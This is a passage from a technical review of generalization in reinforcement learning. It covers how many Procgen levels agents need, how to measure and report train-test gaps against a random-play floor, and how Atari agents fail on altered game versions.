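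This also suggests a reason for the dip in the middle. With 100 levels and 2 billion steps, an agent gets 20 million steps per level and can do well by memorizing. With 1,600 levels, it gets only 1.25 million steps per level, but perhaps still sees too little variety to learn skills that work on any level.

An experiment by Cobbe and colleagues also supports the explanation. In each of eight Procgen games, they chose one hard level on which random play almost never finds a reward. PPO agents trained only on that level scored 0 after 200 million steps, although PPO makes progress on the full range of levels.

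The other result comes from Frogs, a version of *Frogger* made by Justesen and colleagues, in which the player crosses roads and rivers. They gave some agents a new level in every episode, always at the highest difficulty, and after 40 million steps these agents won none of the hard test levels. Other agents started on the easiest levels, and the difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.01 after each win and fell by 0.01 after each loss. These agents won 57% of the hard test levels, so in this game an unlimited supply of levels helped only when it included easy ones.

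An explicit curriculum of this kind can also stall. In Boulderdash, where the player digs for gems under falling boulders, the agents never got past a difficulty of about 0.2. On hard levels they scored 4.9, compared with 8.3 for agents trained on hard levels throughout. None of this directly tests the implicit curriculum in Procgen. A direct test would be to remove the easy levels from a large training set and see whether the score on the remaining levels falls.

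### A fixed sequence of levels

Many Atari games get harder or change their layout as the player advances, so a long game might supply the variety that a single level lacks. Cobbe and colleagues tested this by making Procgen more like Atari. They put the levels of each game in a fixed order and started every episode on the first one. The agent moved to the next level when it completed one and went back to the start when it failed. For the test, they kept the rules but drew the levels at random.

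In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels during training, but the test showed that they had learned almost nothing that worked on other levels. Their rising training scores were therefore a misleading sign of progress.

The sequence was endless in principle, but agents rarely got beyond the 20th level in any game. They had to replay the early levels in every episode to reach the later ones, so most of their experience came from a few levels. In effect, these agents had a training set of at most 20 levels, far fewer than the 500 at which agents begin to generalize.

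The experiment imitates how Atari agents train. It shows that a learning curve on a fixed sequence of levels looks much the same whether or not the agent is learning to play the game in general. Atari games differ from Procgen games in many other ways, so the experiment doesn't show that any particular Atari agent has memorized its game.

### What the number of levels measures

The number of training levels is a proxy for several other things, including how varied the generator is, so these curves don't establish a general rule such as "10,000 levels are enough". Justesen and colleagues' generators could each produce between 10^8 and 10^24 different levels, depending on the difficulty. In Solarfox, a game of collecting gems while dodging bullets, agents trained on generated levels also did well on levels designed by people. In Frogs, the agents that won 57% of the hard generated levels won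 none of the five human-designed ones. One of those five has a river on the player's starting row, which the generator never produces, but Justesen and colleagues could not fully explain the failure on the other four.

Adding levels from the same generator does not add variation in features that the generator keeps fixed. CoinRun, for example, always puts the coin at the far right, and agents trained on it have run past the coin when experimenters moved it elsewhere.

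Games that vary less should need fewer levels. Andres and colleagues found that about 1,000 levels closed the gap in four tasks from MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds with rooms, doors and keys. They attribute the difference from Ninja and Climber to Procgen's greater variability. That is plausible, but the training methods also differed. The Procgen agents used plain PPO, whereas the MiniGrid agents also imitated their own best episodes and got extra rewards for exploring.

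A count of levels also doesn't measure their difficulty. Agents trained on 100 CoinRun levels scored 67% on new ones. CoinRun's three difficulty settings are equally common, so an agent that solved every level at two settings and none at the third would get the same score. The average doesn't show whether the agents failed on a third of the levels at every setting or mainly on the hard ones.

Finally, adding levels means the agent plays each one less often. A CoinRun episode lasts about 100 steps on average, according to Cobbe and colleagues, so 256 million steps amount to roughly 2.6 million episodes. That is about 25,600 plays of each level in a set of 100, and 160 in a set of 16,000. The smaller gap could therefore in principle come from less repetition as well as from more variety. Keeping the number of plays per level constant would not separate these two explanations, because agents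 with more levels would then train for longer.

There is better evidence that more practice on the same levels does not replace training on new ones. The Sonic agent's test scores stopped improving after 50 million steps of joint training. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) reports a similar result for Heist with 200 training levels. After a longer run of 25 million steps, the agents averaged 6.94 on their training levels and 3.00 on new ones, where a random policy gets 3.15. The longer run also used larger batches and fewer updates, so it did not isolate the effect of training time, but nearly all of the agents' improvement was limited to the 200 training levels.

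### Curves from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments mostly show the same pattern, though few measure it as completely as the CoinRun study did. In *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao (2025) trained two agents to cross a 12-by-12 grid with lava in about 40% of its cells: an improved DQN, and Skipper, which plans a route through intermediate targets before it moves. The training sets had 1, 5, 25, 50 or 100 grids, or a new grid in every episode. After training on 50 grids, the DQN agent did well on those grids but badly on new ones, where Skipper did much better. The DQN agent caught up only when it trained on a new grid in every episode. The test grids had more or less lava than the training grids, which makes this test harsher than CoinRun's, but the results suggest that the number of levels an agent needs depends on how it makes decisions as well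 as on the game.

*Stack more levels* (Arimura, Li and Togelius, 2026) examines how many *Super Mario Bros.* levels an agent has to train on to play well on unfamiliar ones. The researchers trained PPO agents on up to 50,000 generated levels and tested them on 1,000 others. All agents earned rewards for making progress and winning. "Killers" also got a bonus for defeating enemies and "collectors" for picking up coins and power-ups, while "runners" got no bonus. The table shows the percentage of test levels won.

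| Training levels | Runner | Killer | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1 | 22.2 | 20.2 |
| 1,000 | 46.2 | 54.0 | 53.5 |
| 10,000 | 63.0 | 82.3 | 75.1 |
| 50,000 | 64.8 | 68.0 | 85.5 |

These percentages overstate how reliably the agent wins, because a level counts as won if the agent succeeds in any of ten attempts. An agent with a one-in-five chance of winning each attempt would score 89%. Arimura and colleagues also give no scores on the training levels, so their results show that test performance rose but not how large the gap was. Their test levels were also slightly atypical, because they kept only levels with more than ten coins and more than ten enemies.

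Between 10,000 and 50,000 training levels, the collector kept improving, the runner stopped improving and the killer got worse. Arimura and colleagues suggest that the killer had too little practice. All the agents trained for the same total time, so those with 50,000 levels saw each one less often, and fighting enemies is riskier than running past them. The researchers did not test this explanation by training the killer for longer. If they are right, adding levels without training for longer may produce a worse agent.

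In robotics, more training tasks have not always helped. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) trained an existing policy with reinforcement learning on up to 64 tasks from LIBERO, a collection of manipulation tasks. Success rates generally rose on the training tasks, but not on new ones, where one of the two methods made the policy clearly worse. LIBERO tasks often differ in their objects, movements and goals, so they have less in common than CoinRun levels do, and even 64 CoinRun levels would be a very small training set.

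Language models trained by reinforcement learning to act as agents show a similar gap between environments. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained models in one text-based environment at a time and found larger gains in that environment than in others. Most models still improved somewhat in the other environments, but 7-billion-parameter models trained on BabyAI, a set of grid-world instructions, fell from 28.6 to 10.3 on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Adding environments also appears to help language models. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) trained them on collections of up to 256 kinds of generated problem, such as sorting and Sudoku, and the larger collections gave better results on 50 kinds not used in training.

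## How to measure and read a train-test gap

Two people can test the same trained agent on the same game and report different gaps, because the result depends on which levels they draw, how the agent picks its actions and how many training runs they average. Anyone who reports a gap can avoid the common errors by working in this order:

1. Divide the level seeds into a training set, a validation set for tuning and a test set.
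2. Save one trained network and decide how to turn its outputs into actions.
3. Test that network on the training levels and the test levels in exactly the same way.
4. Test a policy that acts at random on the same levels.
5. Repeat the training several times and report the average gap with an interval.

### Keeping the test levels out of tuning

Procgen numbers its levels, so an experimenter can reserve a block of them by giving a starting number and a count. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains on levels 0 to 199 and evaluates on levels from 200 upward. With only two blocks, an experimenter who wants to know which learning rate works best on new levels has to look at the test scores. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020), for example, compared settings of its method by average test return over all 16 games, with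 four runs per setting.

The best of several noisy scores is usually too high, an effect Patterson and colleagues call maximization bias. Suppose ten settings are equally good, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The highest of the ten scores will on average be 0.46 above the true value, and the highest of 100 will be 0.75 above it. Reporting the highest score overstates the test return and usually makes the gap look smaller than it is.

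Patterson and colleagues describe a common remedy, which is to choose the setting with one group of runs, train it again with new random seeds, and report only the new scores. They apply this to training runs, but the same reasoning holds for levels. In Procgen, one could train on levels 0 to 199, tune on levels 200 to 1,199, and save levels 10,000 and up for the final test. The final score is then a fair estimate for the chosen setting, though noise in the tuning scores may have led to a better setting being rejected.

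*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2020 Procgen competition whose organizers kept four games secret. Teams submitted their training code, and the organizers ran it on 200 levels per game and tested the agents on 1,000 random levels. But each team's final score was the best of three trials, which reintroduces some upward bias. If the noise is normally distributed, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high.

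### One network, one rule for choosing actions

Many experimenters let the agent play test levels while training continues and report a running average over recent episodes, instead of testing a checkpoint (a copy of the network saved at one point in training). The agent doesn't learn from the test episodes, but its network keeps changing, so the average mixes several versions of the policy. Often it mixes only a few. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, a September 2026 study by Abhisek Keshari, most agents updated their policy every 4,096 steps, so 100 episodes of 100 steps would span two or three updates. The larger drawback is that the average doesn't correspond to any saved policy that someone could later test on other levels or compare with a random policy.

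Reporting the best score reached at any time during training causes bigger errors. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) examined two Atari methods, DER and CURL. CURL had appeared better, but its scores came from a protocol that involved taking a maximum. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, its result was far above CURL's published one.

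The tester also has to decide how the agent picks actions. A DQN agent takes the action with the highest estimated value. A PPO agent samples from its action probabilities during training, and in a test it can either keep sampling or always take the most probable action. The choice makes little difference when one action has nearly all the probability, but the two rules produce very different behaviour when the network gives, for example, 40% to left and 35% to right.

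An agent that always takes its most probable action can get stuck, because if that action changes nothing, it will choose it again. One team in the Procgen competition saw this happen, but also thought that sampling from the agent's original action probabilities made it die early through random moves. The team instead sampled from a sharpened distribution that favoured the likelier actions, and its scores improved in every game.

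### The same test on both sets of levels

The training and test scores should come from the same program, with the same action rule, time limit and number of episodes. Differences in how episodes are collected are easy to miss. Testers usually run many copies of a game in parallel, and if they keep the first 128 episodes to finish, they get too many short ones. Taking an equal number from each copy avoids this.

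Procgen also picks its levels unpredictably unless the tester sets a seed, so two tests of the same network can use different levels. Keshari compared two kinds of network on three separate draws of held-out levels from the Procgen game Heist. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the networks were equally good. The p-values for the individual draws ranged from 0.028 to 0.27, so whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the draw.

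An implausible gap may mean that the two scores are not comparable. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists one earlier method as scoring 2.6 on the training levels of StarPilot, a shooting game, and 27.9 on the test levels. Both sets of levels come from the same generator, so the training levels cannot be that much harder by chance. The two scores probably measure different things.

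### The random floor

The random floor is the return of a policy that picks actions uniformly at random, measured on the same levels and in the same way as the agent's return. It takes minutes to measure, and it shows when an agent's gap is small only because its training and test scores are both poor, as with the random agent in the corridors. Cobbe and colleagues found such gaps in some Procgen games.

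Keshari's CoinRun agents had a tiny train-test gap mostly because they had learned little on either set. They averaged a reward of 5.74 on training levels and 5.72 on held-out ones, a gap of 0.02. The coin is worth 10, so they solved about 57% of new levels, compared with 33% for random play and about half for an agent trained without seeing the screen.

The floor needs measuring on both sets, because one set may be easier. In Heist, random play scored 3.54 on the training levels and 3.15 on the held-out ones, a "gap" of 0.39 for a policy that has learned nothing. (The standard error of that difference is about 0.34, so it may itself be chance.)

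### How many runs, and what kind of interval

Running more test episodes measures one trained network's score more precisely, but measuring how much the result varies between training runs requires training again from new random seeds. The gap should be computed within each run and then averaged, because a run that does well on the training levels tends to do well on the test levels too, and the subtraction removes this shared variation. For six runs on Miner, a digging game, Keshari's 95% interval for the gap was 1.05 to 1.97. Treating the training and test averages as independent would make it nearly twice as wide.

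The usual confidence interval for the average gap over n runs is that average plus or minus t·s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the gap across runs and t depends on n. For a 95% interval, t is 4.303 with three runs and 2.262 with ten, so the interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations each way with three runs and 0.7 with ten.

This formula assumes that results follow a bell curve, but they often don't. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained agents 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks, using two algorithms. Only about 32% of the resulting distributions were compatible with a bell curve. On one pendulum task, 30% of PPO runs failed outright, and the usual summary of the mean plus or minus one standard deviation left them out.

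The bootstrap avoids the assumption. It draws n gaps with replacement from the n measured ones, averages them, repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. But it can't account for outcomes that are missing from the measured runs. Patterson and colleagues studied a case in which about 5% of DQN runs did very badly. Ten runs have a 0.95^10, or about 60%, chance of including none of these failures, and the bootstrap interval will then be too narrow and too optimistic. Patterson and colleagues conclude that five runs are almost never enough for a strong claim and that 30 can be too few. Agarwal and colleagues found that when they pooled results over many games, bootstrap intervals worked well from about ten runs but were too narrow with three.

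A confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average, and it narrows with more runs. Someone who plans to deploy a single trained agent needs to know how much individual runs differ, and more runs will not reduce that variation. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend showing it by reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of runs.

Researchers disagree about significance tests. Agarwal and colleagues advise against them because the tests turn a matter of degree into a yes or no, and readers often take "not significant" to mean "no effect". They prefer to estimate how likely one method is to beat another. In published Procgen results with ten runs per game, they found that many claimed improvements had only a 50–70% chance of beating the method they were compared with on a randomly chosen game, and one had a 40–50% chance.

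Keshari uses tests and corrects for the number of games. Eight independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 34% of the time, so labeling each game requires some correction. For a single gap, the interval is more informative than a test because it also shows how large the gap might be.

### Eight Procgen games measured against the floor

Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each of eight Procgen games for 8 million steps, with six runs per game. Three runs used the standard IMPALA network, and three used a variant that combines image features at several scales. Under each action rule, each of the 48 final checkpoints played 384 episodes on its training levels and 384 on a set of 100 held-out levels. The random policy played the same draws of levels. The table gives average returns, with gaps computed before rounding.

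| Game | Training, sampled | Held-out, sampled | Gap | Held-out floor | Held-out, most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 18.12 | 18.35 | −0.23 | 1.67 | 17.89 |
| FruitBot | 24.10 | 22.89 | 1.22 | −2.66 | 25.79 |
| BigFish | 4.40 | 2.82 | 1.58 | 0.84 | 3.19 |
| CoinRun | 5.74 | 5.72 | 0.02 | 3.28 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 7.48 | 5.93 | 1.55 | 1.17 | 0.60 |
| Dodgeball | 1.69 | 1.09 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
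| BossFight | 1.70 | 1.36 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 2.28 |
| Heist | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 | 3.15 | 0.45 |

With sampled actions, the agents scored significantly above the held-out floor in five games. The results for BigFish and BossFight were inconclusive because the two kinds of network scored very differently, even though all six runs in each game were above the floor.

Miner and Heist have almost the same gap, 1.55 and 1.54, but the agents' scores on new levels compare very differently with those of random play. In Miner, the agents scored about five times as much as random play. In Heist, their score was not distinguishable from that of random play. A Heist level gives a reward of either 10 or 0, so the scores mean that the agents finished about 29% of new levels and random play finished about 32%. Six runs were too few to establish that the agents and random play perform equally well in Heist.

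The rule for choosing actions mattered most in Miner. The same networks scored 5.93 with sampled actions but 0.60 when they always took their most probable action, which put all six runs below the floor. In Heist, the score fell from 2.88 to 0.45. But in FruitBot, where sampling adds mistakes to a policy that already works, taking the most probable action did better in all six runs. No fixed correction can therefore convert a score under one rule into a score under the other.

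Keshari considers two reasons why always taking the most probable action might do worse than random play. The agent may repeat a failing sequence that random moves would eventually break. Or the probability of moving in one direction may be split among several actions. In Miner, three of Procgen's 15 actions move the player left. If the network gives each of those 20% and gives "up" 25%, the most probable action is "up", although the agent would go left 60% of the time when sampling.

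To test for vote-splitting, Keshari added the probabilities of equivalent actions before picking the largest. This changed the chosen move on 38% of steps in Miner, but the score stayed below the floor, at 0.47. Repetition is therefore the more likely explanation, but the test is approximate because some actions are equivalent only in certain situations.

Duplicate actions also distort entropy, which many experimenters log to see whether a policy has converged. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability across actions, from zero if one action gets all of it to ln 15, about 2.71, if all 15 are equally likely. About two-thirds of the Miner agents' entropy of 2.09 came from spreading probability over actions with identical effects, so their behavior was less random than the total suggests. Comparing the return with the floor is a better check.

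### Miner worked through

Take Miner's average returns with sampled actions, 7.48 on the training levels and 5.93 on the held-out ones.

Gap = 7.48 − 5.93 = 1.55

This is in Miner's own points, so it cannot be compared with a gap in StarPilot, where scores run much higher. For comparisons between games, Cobbe and colleagues define a normalized return:

R_norm = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

R_min is the score of an agent trained with its view of the screen blanked out, and R_max is the highest achievable score or an estimate of it. For the easy version of Miner, R_min is 1.5 and R_max is 13.

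Normalized training return = (7.48 − 1.5) / 11.5 = 0.52
Normalized held-out return = (5.93 − 1.5) / 11.5 = 0.39

The normalized gap is 1.55 / 11.5, or 0.13. The normalization constants depend on the version of the game. R_max for the hard version is 20, and using it here would wrongly lower the held-out figure from 0.39 to 0.24.

The floors are 1.24 on the training levels and 1.17 on the held-out levels.

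Training margin = 7.48 − 1.24 = 6.24
Held-out margin = 5.93 − 1.17 = 4.76

The agents overfitted, but on new levels they kept about three-quarters (4.76 / 6.24) of their advantage over random play.

The same checkpoints look quite different if they take their most probable action:

| | Sampled | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|
| Training return | 7.48 | 1.21 |
| Held-out return | 5.93 | 0.60 |
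| Gap | 1.55 | 0.61 |
| Normalized held-out return | 0.39 | −0.08 |
| Held-out margin over floor | 4.76 | −0.57 |

When the agents take their most probable action, they no longer play better than chance on either the training or the test levels. The gap also shrinks from 1.55 to 0.61, so comparing only the gaps would give the false impression that the agents generalize better this way.

Some papers divide by PPO's score instead of using fixed constants, which gives great weight to games where PPO does badly. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* reports that on BigFish test levels, PPO scored 3.7 and the paper's proposed method scored 18.5, which is 500% of PPO's score but only 0.45 on the normalized scale. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the fixed constants for this reason.

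### What published code does

Keshari also read the released test code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025, including the benchmark's own. Eleven test agents on held-out levels, and all eleven sample the actions of PPO and similar agents. Nine of them don't explicitly set sampling where the test code selects an action. Three inherit a default setting, and six reuse the sampling step from training. Those six also report running averages instead of testing a fixed checkpoint.

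The audit doesn't show that any published score is wrong. Sampling actions tests the policy that PPO trained, and Keshari found no project whose code measured training and test levels by different procedures. Comparing scores across projects is risky, though, because the same Miner agent could appear ten times better in one paper than in another if one researcher samples actions and the other takes the most probable action.

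### How far to trust these results

The agents trained for only 8 million steps, about a third of the usual 25 million for these games. In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, PPO agents trained for 25 million steps scored 11.7 on Miner's training levels and 8.4 on new ones. The Miner result therefore describes agents partway through learning, and Keshari did not train them for longer. Keshari did train agents for 25 million steps on three other games. When they always took the most probable action, the Heist agents still scored well below the floor on held-out levels, at 0.92 against 3.15, while the StarPilot and FruitBot agents stayed far above theirs. The agents trained for 8 million steps did about as well as the PPO baseline in the 2020 competition, which also allowed 8 million steps and 200 levels. Their average normalized held-out return was 0.19,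 and the baseline scored 0.20 over a larger set of games. The winning team reached 0.61 under the same limits.

Six runs per game are few, especially split between two kinds of network. The study also has a single author, Keshari, who wrote the analysis plan after seeing a first set of results. Keshari discloses this and reports that the planned tests changed one count. When agents took the most probable action, a simpler rule had put three games at or below the floor, whereas the planned test put two significantly below it.

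*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* independently supports the Heist result. PPO averaged 7.1 on the training levels and 2.5 on test levels over ten runs of 25 million steps. That test score is again no better than the random play Keshari measured, although the two studies used different test programs.

Random play is also an easy standard to beat. The Dodgeball agents scored 1.09 on held-out levels, significantly above the random-play score of 0.47, but an agent trained without seeing the screen scored 1.5. A tester who wants evidence that an agent responds to the screen should also compare it with a blind agent.

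## Testing agents on altered versions of their games

Atari games have no level seeds to hold back for testing, as Procgen games do, so researchers can instead change the game, for example by recolouring the cars, freezing the opponent or starting the player somewhere new. The trained agent then plays the altered game without further learning. This approach is also useful for games with a level generator, because the generator keeps some features the same in every level, and only a deliberate change can reveal whether an agent relies on them.

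Because an altered game may simply be harder, a lower score needs a control before it counts as evidence of overfitting.

### Separating overfitting from difficulty

The usual control is a second agent of the same kind, trained from scratch in the altered game. Let H be the first agent's score in the original game, T its score in the altered game, and S the second agent's score in the altered game. The first agent's fall in score then splits into two parts:

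H − T = (H − S) + (S − T)

An agent may score lower on an altered version of its game because that version is harder for its kind of learner, or because the agent trained on a different version. Training a second agent on the altered version separates the two effects. In the Atari game Freeway, a chicken scores a point each time it crosses a busy road. In one experiment, a DQN agent trained on the original game scored 31.4 there and 15.8 on an altered version, while a DQN agent trained on the altered version scored 29.9 on it. Of the 15.6 points the first agent lost, 1.5 came from the altered game's difficulty and 14.1 from having trained on the original.

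This split can overstate difficulty, since the second agent may fail to learn an altered game that a competent player would find easy, perhaps because it never finds the first reward. A tester can guard against this by choosing changes that should make the game easier, such as stopping the traffic. But the obstacle being changed should not also be a source of points, as enemies are in most shooting games.

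Another option is to change the starting state but not the rules. Witty and colleagues point out that the agent can then return to familiar situations, where its learned policy is still right. New rules could make that policy wrong everywhere. Changing one feature at a time also shows which feature the agent depends on.

### DQN in unfamiliar flavours

Many Atari games came with alternative modes and difficulty settings, which Machado and colleagues made available in the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE). Each combination of mode and difficulty is called a flavour. The ALE has 48 games with more than one flavour, and 414 flavours in all. Commercial designers made them decades ago to entertain people, so they weren't chosen to make a learning agent look good or bad, but they weren't matched for difficulty either.

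Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, trained DQN agents for 50 million frames in the default flavours of four games, then tested them in nine of the other flavours. They scored the agents over 100 episodes in each test flavour and averaged five runs. Sticky actions were on throughout, so the agents could not have relied on memorized timing. The last column of the table gives the score for repeating the best single action all game.

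| Game (default score) | Change | Trained on default | Trained on this flavour | Best single action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway (31.4) | More and faster traffic, with buses | 0.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Freeway | The same, and a collision sends the chicken back to the start | 0.1 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Freeway | Some cars speed up and slow down | 15.8 | 29.9 | 7.5 |
| HERO (9,034) | Starts at level 5 | 82 | 1,425 | 76 |
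| HERO | Starts at level 10 | 34 | 326 | 12 |
| Breakout (72.5) | Bricks invisible until hit | 43.4 | 67.6 | 1.8 |
| Space Invaders (698.8) | Shields move from side to side | 258.9 | 753.6 | 192.6 |
| Space Invaders | Moving shields and a wider ship | 140.4 | 698.5 | 180.9 |
| Space Invaders | Aliens hidden until hit | 179.0 | 518.0 | 174.6 |

The clearest evidence of overfitting comes from Space Invaders. DQN agents trained on the default game lost 63% of their score when the shields moved. Moving shields do not make the game harder for DQN, since agents trained with them scored slightly more than agents did in the default game. When the ship was also wider, the agents trained on the default lost 80% of their score and did no better than a ship that repeats one action. Agents trained on that version matched the default score almost exactly.

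The fall from 31.4 to 0.2 in Freeway is the most dramatic result but harder to interpret. Agents trained in that flavour averaged only 4.8, so by the formula above, difficulty accounts for 26.6 of the 31.2 points lost. However, the standard deviation across the five runs was 9.3, which suggests that most runs hardly scored and one or two did well. The default-trained agents reached 22.5 in the flavour after a further 50 million frames of practice there, so it is hard to learn from scratch but not so hard to play. The last column shows that walking straight up without looking scores about 5, so an agent that scores 0.2 has failed at something very simple.

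The flavour with cars that change speed is a fairer test. The agents scored 15.8 in it, about half the 29.9 scored by agents trained there. They achieved 37% of those agents' improvement over the single-action baseline, (15.8 − 7.5) / (29.9 − 7.5). The flavour may differ from the default in more than its varying speeds, because Farebrother and colleagues describe it both as the default game with varying speeds and as a version of the faster traffic with buses. A chicken that only walks up scores 23.0 in the default but 7.5 here, so the new traffic is harder to cross blindly.

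HERO's flavours are closer to held-out levels, because the player explores caves to rescue a miner and each level has a different maze. Default-trained agents reached level 3 or 4 on their own, but when they started at level 5 they scored 82 points, barely more than they would have scored by repeating a single action. Level 5 adds few new game mechanics, so Farebrother and colleagues suspect that the agents had memorized routes. But agents trained at level 5 also did far worse than agents trained at level 1, so the low score may partly reflect a harder level.

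The agents transferred best in Breakout. They reached 64% of the score of agents trained with invisible bricks, probably because returning the ball does not require seeing the bricks.

### How transfer rises and falls during training

To see whether the agent had ever been better at the altered games than it was at the end of training, Farebrother and colleagues saved the network every 500,000 frames and tested each copy in the other flavours. In the two Freeway flavours with buses, scores at first rose as the agent improved at the default game, then fell while the default score kept improving. Overfitting produces the same pattern in supervised learning when a model trains for too long.

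The fall is better evidence of overfitting than a low final score, because the altered game's difficulty can't explain it. Every saved copy played the same game, and an earlier copy played it better. But the pattern was clear only in those two flavours. Performance levelled off in the third Freeway flavour, and the other games showed no peak as pronounced.

The early peak may also have come from half-trained agents walking up most of the time, which scores about 5 points in the first of these flavours, rather than from any skill at dodging unfamiliar traffic. The agents may then have learned to wait for gaps in the default traffic. That would still be overfitting, since they would have replaced a crude rule that works in every flavour with a refined one that works in only one. When Farebrother and colleagues added regularization, which discourages a network from fitting its training data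 too closely, the final score in the first flavour rose from 0.2 to 5.8.

### Small changes in Amidar

Flavours change whatever the game's original designers chose, often several things at once. Witty and colleagues rebuilt Amidar to control the changes more finely. In this game, players walk along a grid of 88 line segments, earn a reward for each segment the first time they cover it, and lose if they touch any of five enemies. The rebuilt version, Intervenidar, lets a tester move the player or the enemies, fill in segments and add new ones.

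Witty and colleagues tested agents in unreachable states, meaning states that no sequence of actions in the normal game can produce. They chose this over withholding part of an agent's recorded experience because withheld experience would not show how narrowly the agent had explored, and a large environment will keep producing new situations after the agent is deployed. This objection does not apply to held-out levels like those in Procgen.

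The agents used DQN with three later improvements and trained until their reward levelled off, at about 50 million actions. Witty and colleagues then made one of five changes before each test game began. They also trained a separate agent on each changed version to check its difficulty. The table gives these agents' scores as a percentage of the original agent's score in the unaltered game.

| Change | Score of an agent trained with it |
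|---|---|
| One new line segment in a random place | 94% |
| Player starts in a random place, away from enemies | 90% |
| One to four segments already filled in | 77% |
| One enemy shifted 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| One to four enemies removed | 14% |

The original agent did worst with a random starting place and with segments filled in. It mostly stood still and often lost without covering any segments. In one example, filling in one segment cut its reward to about a tenth, even though the board was then closer to completion. Agents trained with these two changes scored 90% and 77%, so the difficulty of the altered games can explain only a small part of the failure.

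The 14% figure is odd, because removing enemies should make Amidar easier for a competent player. Something probably went wrong in training the control agent, so its score is useless as a measure of the altered game's difficulty, and this reasoning is a better guide.

Witty and colleagues also started the agent from off-policy states, which they produced by taking random actions or by having a person or another agent begin the game. In the games they plotted step by step, the agent survived longer from these states than from unreachable states. A tester who used only random actions or human starts would have underestimated the problem.

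The training method made a large difference. In one variant, each training game began with 50 random actions, which took the agent to a wider range of positions. These agents did better than the original in every test, and scored nearly twice as much from human starts and all the unreachable states. When an enemy was shifted, they scored close to the agent that had trained with that change. Stopping training early and some reductions in network size also helped slightly.

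Those gains suggest that much of the original failure happened because the training game varied so little. The player always started in the same place, the enemies followed a fixed timetable, and nothing in the game was random. An agent could do well by following a route it knew, much as the Brute did, but would then do badly anywhere else. The result may therefore be more extreme than it would be for an agent trained with sticky actions. However, the default-trained DQN agents in Space Invaders were trained with sticky actions and also did badly after small changes.

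Witty and colleagues cite one earlier success as evidence that agents can pass such tests. In 2017, Kansky and colleagues presented Schema Networks, a method that learns cause-and-effect rules about objects, and applied it to variants of Breakout. It coped well with such changes, but it worked from a description of the game's objects. According to Witty and colleagues, as of 2018 nobody had shown that a deep reinforcement learning agent could do the same from pixels.

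### HackAtari and the Pong shortcut

Rebuilding a game takes a lot of work. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) instead alters the original games while they run. A game's code is hard to read, but the console's memory holds the position, colour and speed of many objects, and a tester who knows which cell holds a value can overwrite that value on every frame. In Freeway, for example, cells 77 to 86 store the cars' colours. Finding the right cell takes some trial and error. Pong, for instance, stores the opponent's position in two cells and immediately undoes any change to one of them.

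HackAtari provides 50 variations on 16 games. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents for 10 million frames, with three runs for each game, and tested them on nine variations. They also trained other agents on the variations and had at least three people play each game. The table shows average scores.

| Game and change | PPO, original | PPO, altered | PPO trained on altered | People, original | People, altered |
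|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |
| Freeway, equal car speeds | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Freeway, one car colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Frostbite, ice stands still | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 | 29,360 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
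| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Pong, opponent stands still | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |

PPO's score fell in all nine games, while people's scores rose in all but Boxing. The Ms. Pac-Man test is close to a test on a held-out level because it puts the agents in an unfamiliar maze. They scored 456 there, compared with 2,228 for agents trained in that maze and 135 for random play. They therefore achieved only about 15% of the improvement over random play that agents trained in the maze did.

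The zeros in Donkey Kong and Kangaroo are a different kind of failure. Agents trained without barrels or enemies also scored 0, because they never reached the end of the level, which was now the way to score. In the original Kangaroo, the player is meant to rescue a young kangaroo at the top of the screen but also gets points for punching monkeys, which may be how PPO scored 1,838. The variation removed this source of points. The zeros show that the agents had not learned the main goal of the game, but agents that had never explored that far would fail in the same way without overfitting.

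PPO agents trained on the original Pong scored 16.0 in that game but −12.6 when the opponent stood still after returning the ball. Pong scores range from −21 to 21, so the agents went from winning comfortably to losing heavily. The change makes the opponent easier to beat, and agents trained on the altered game scored 18.1.

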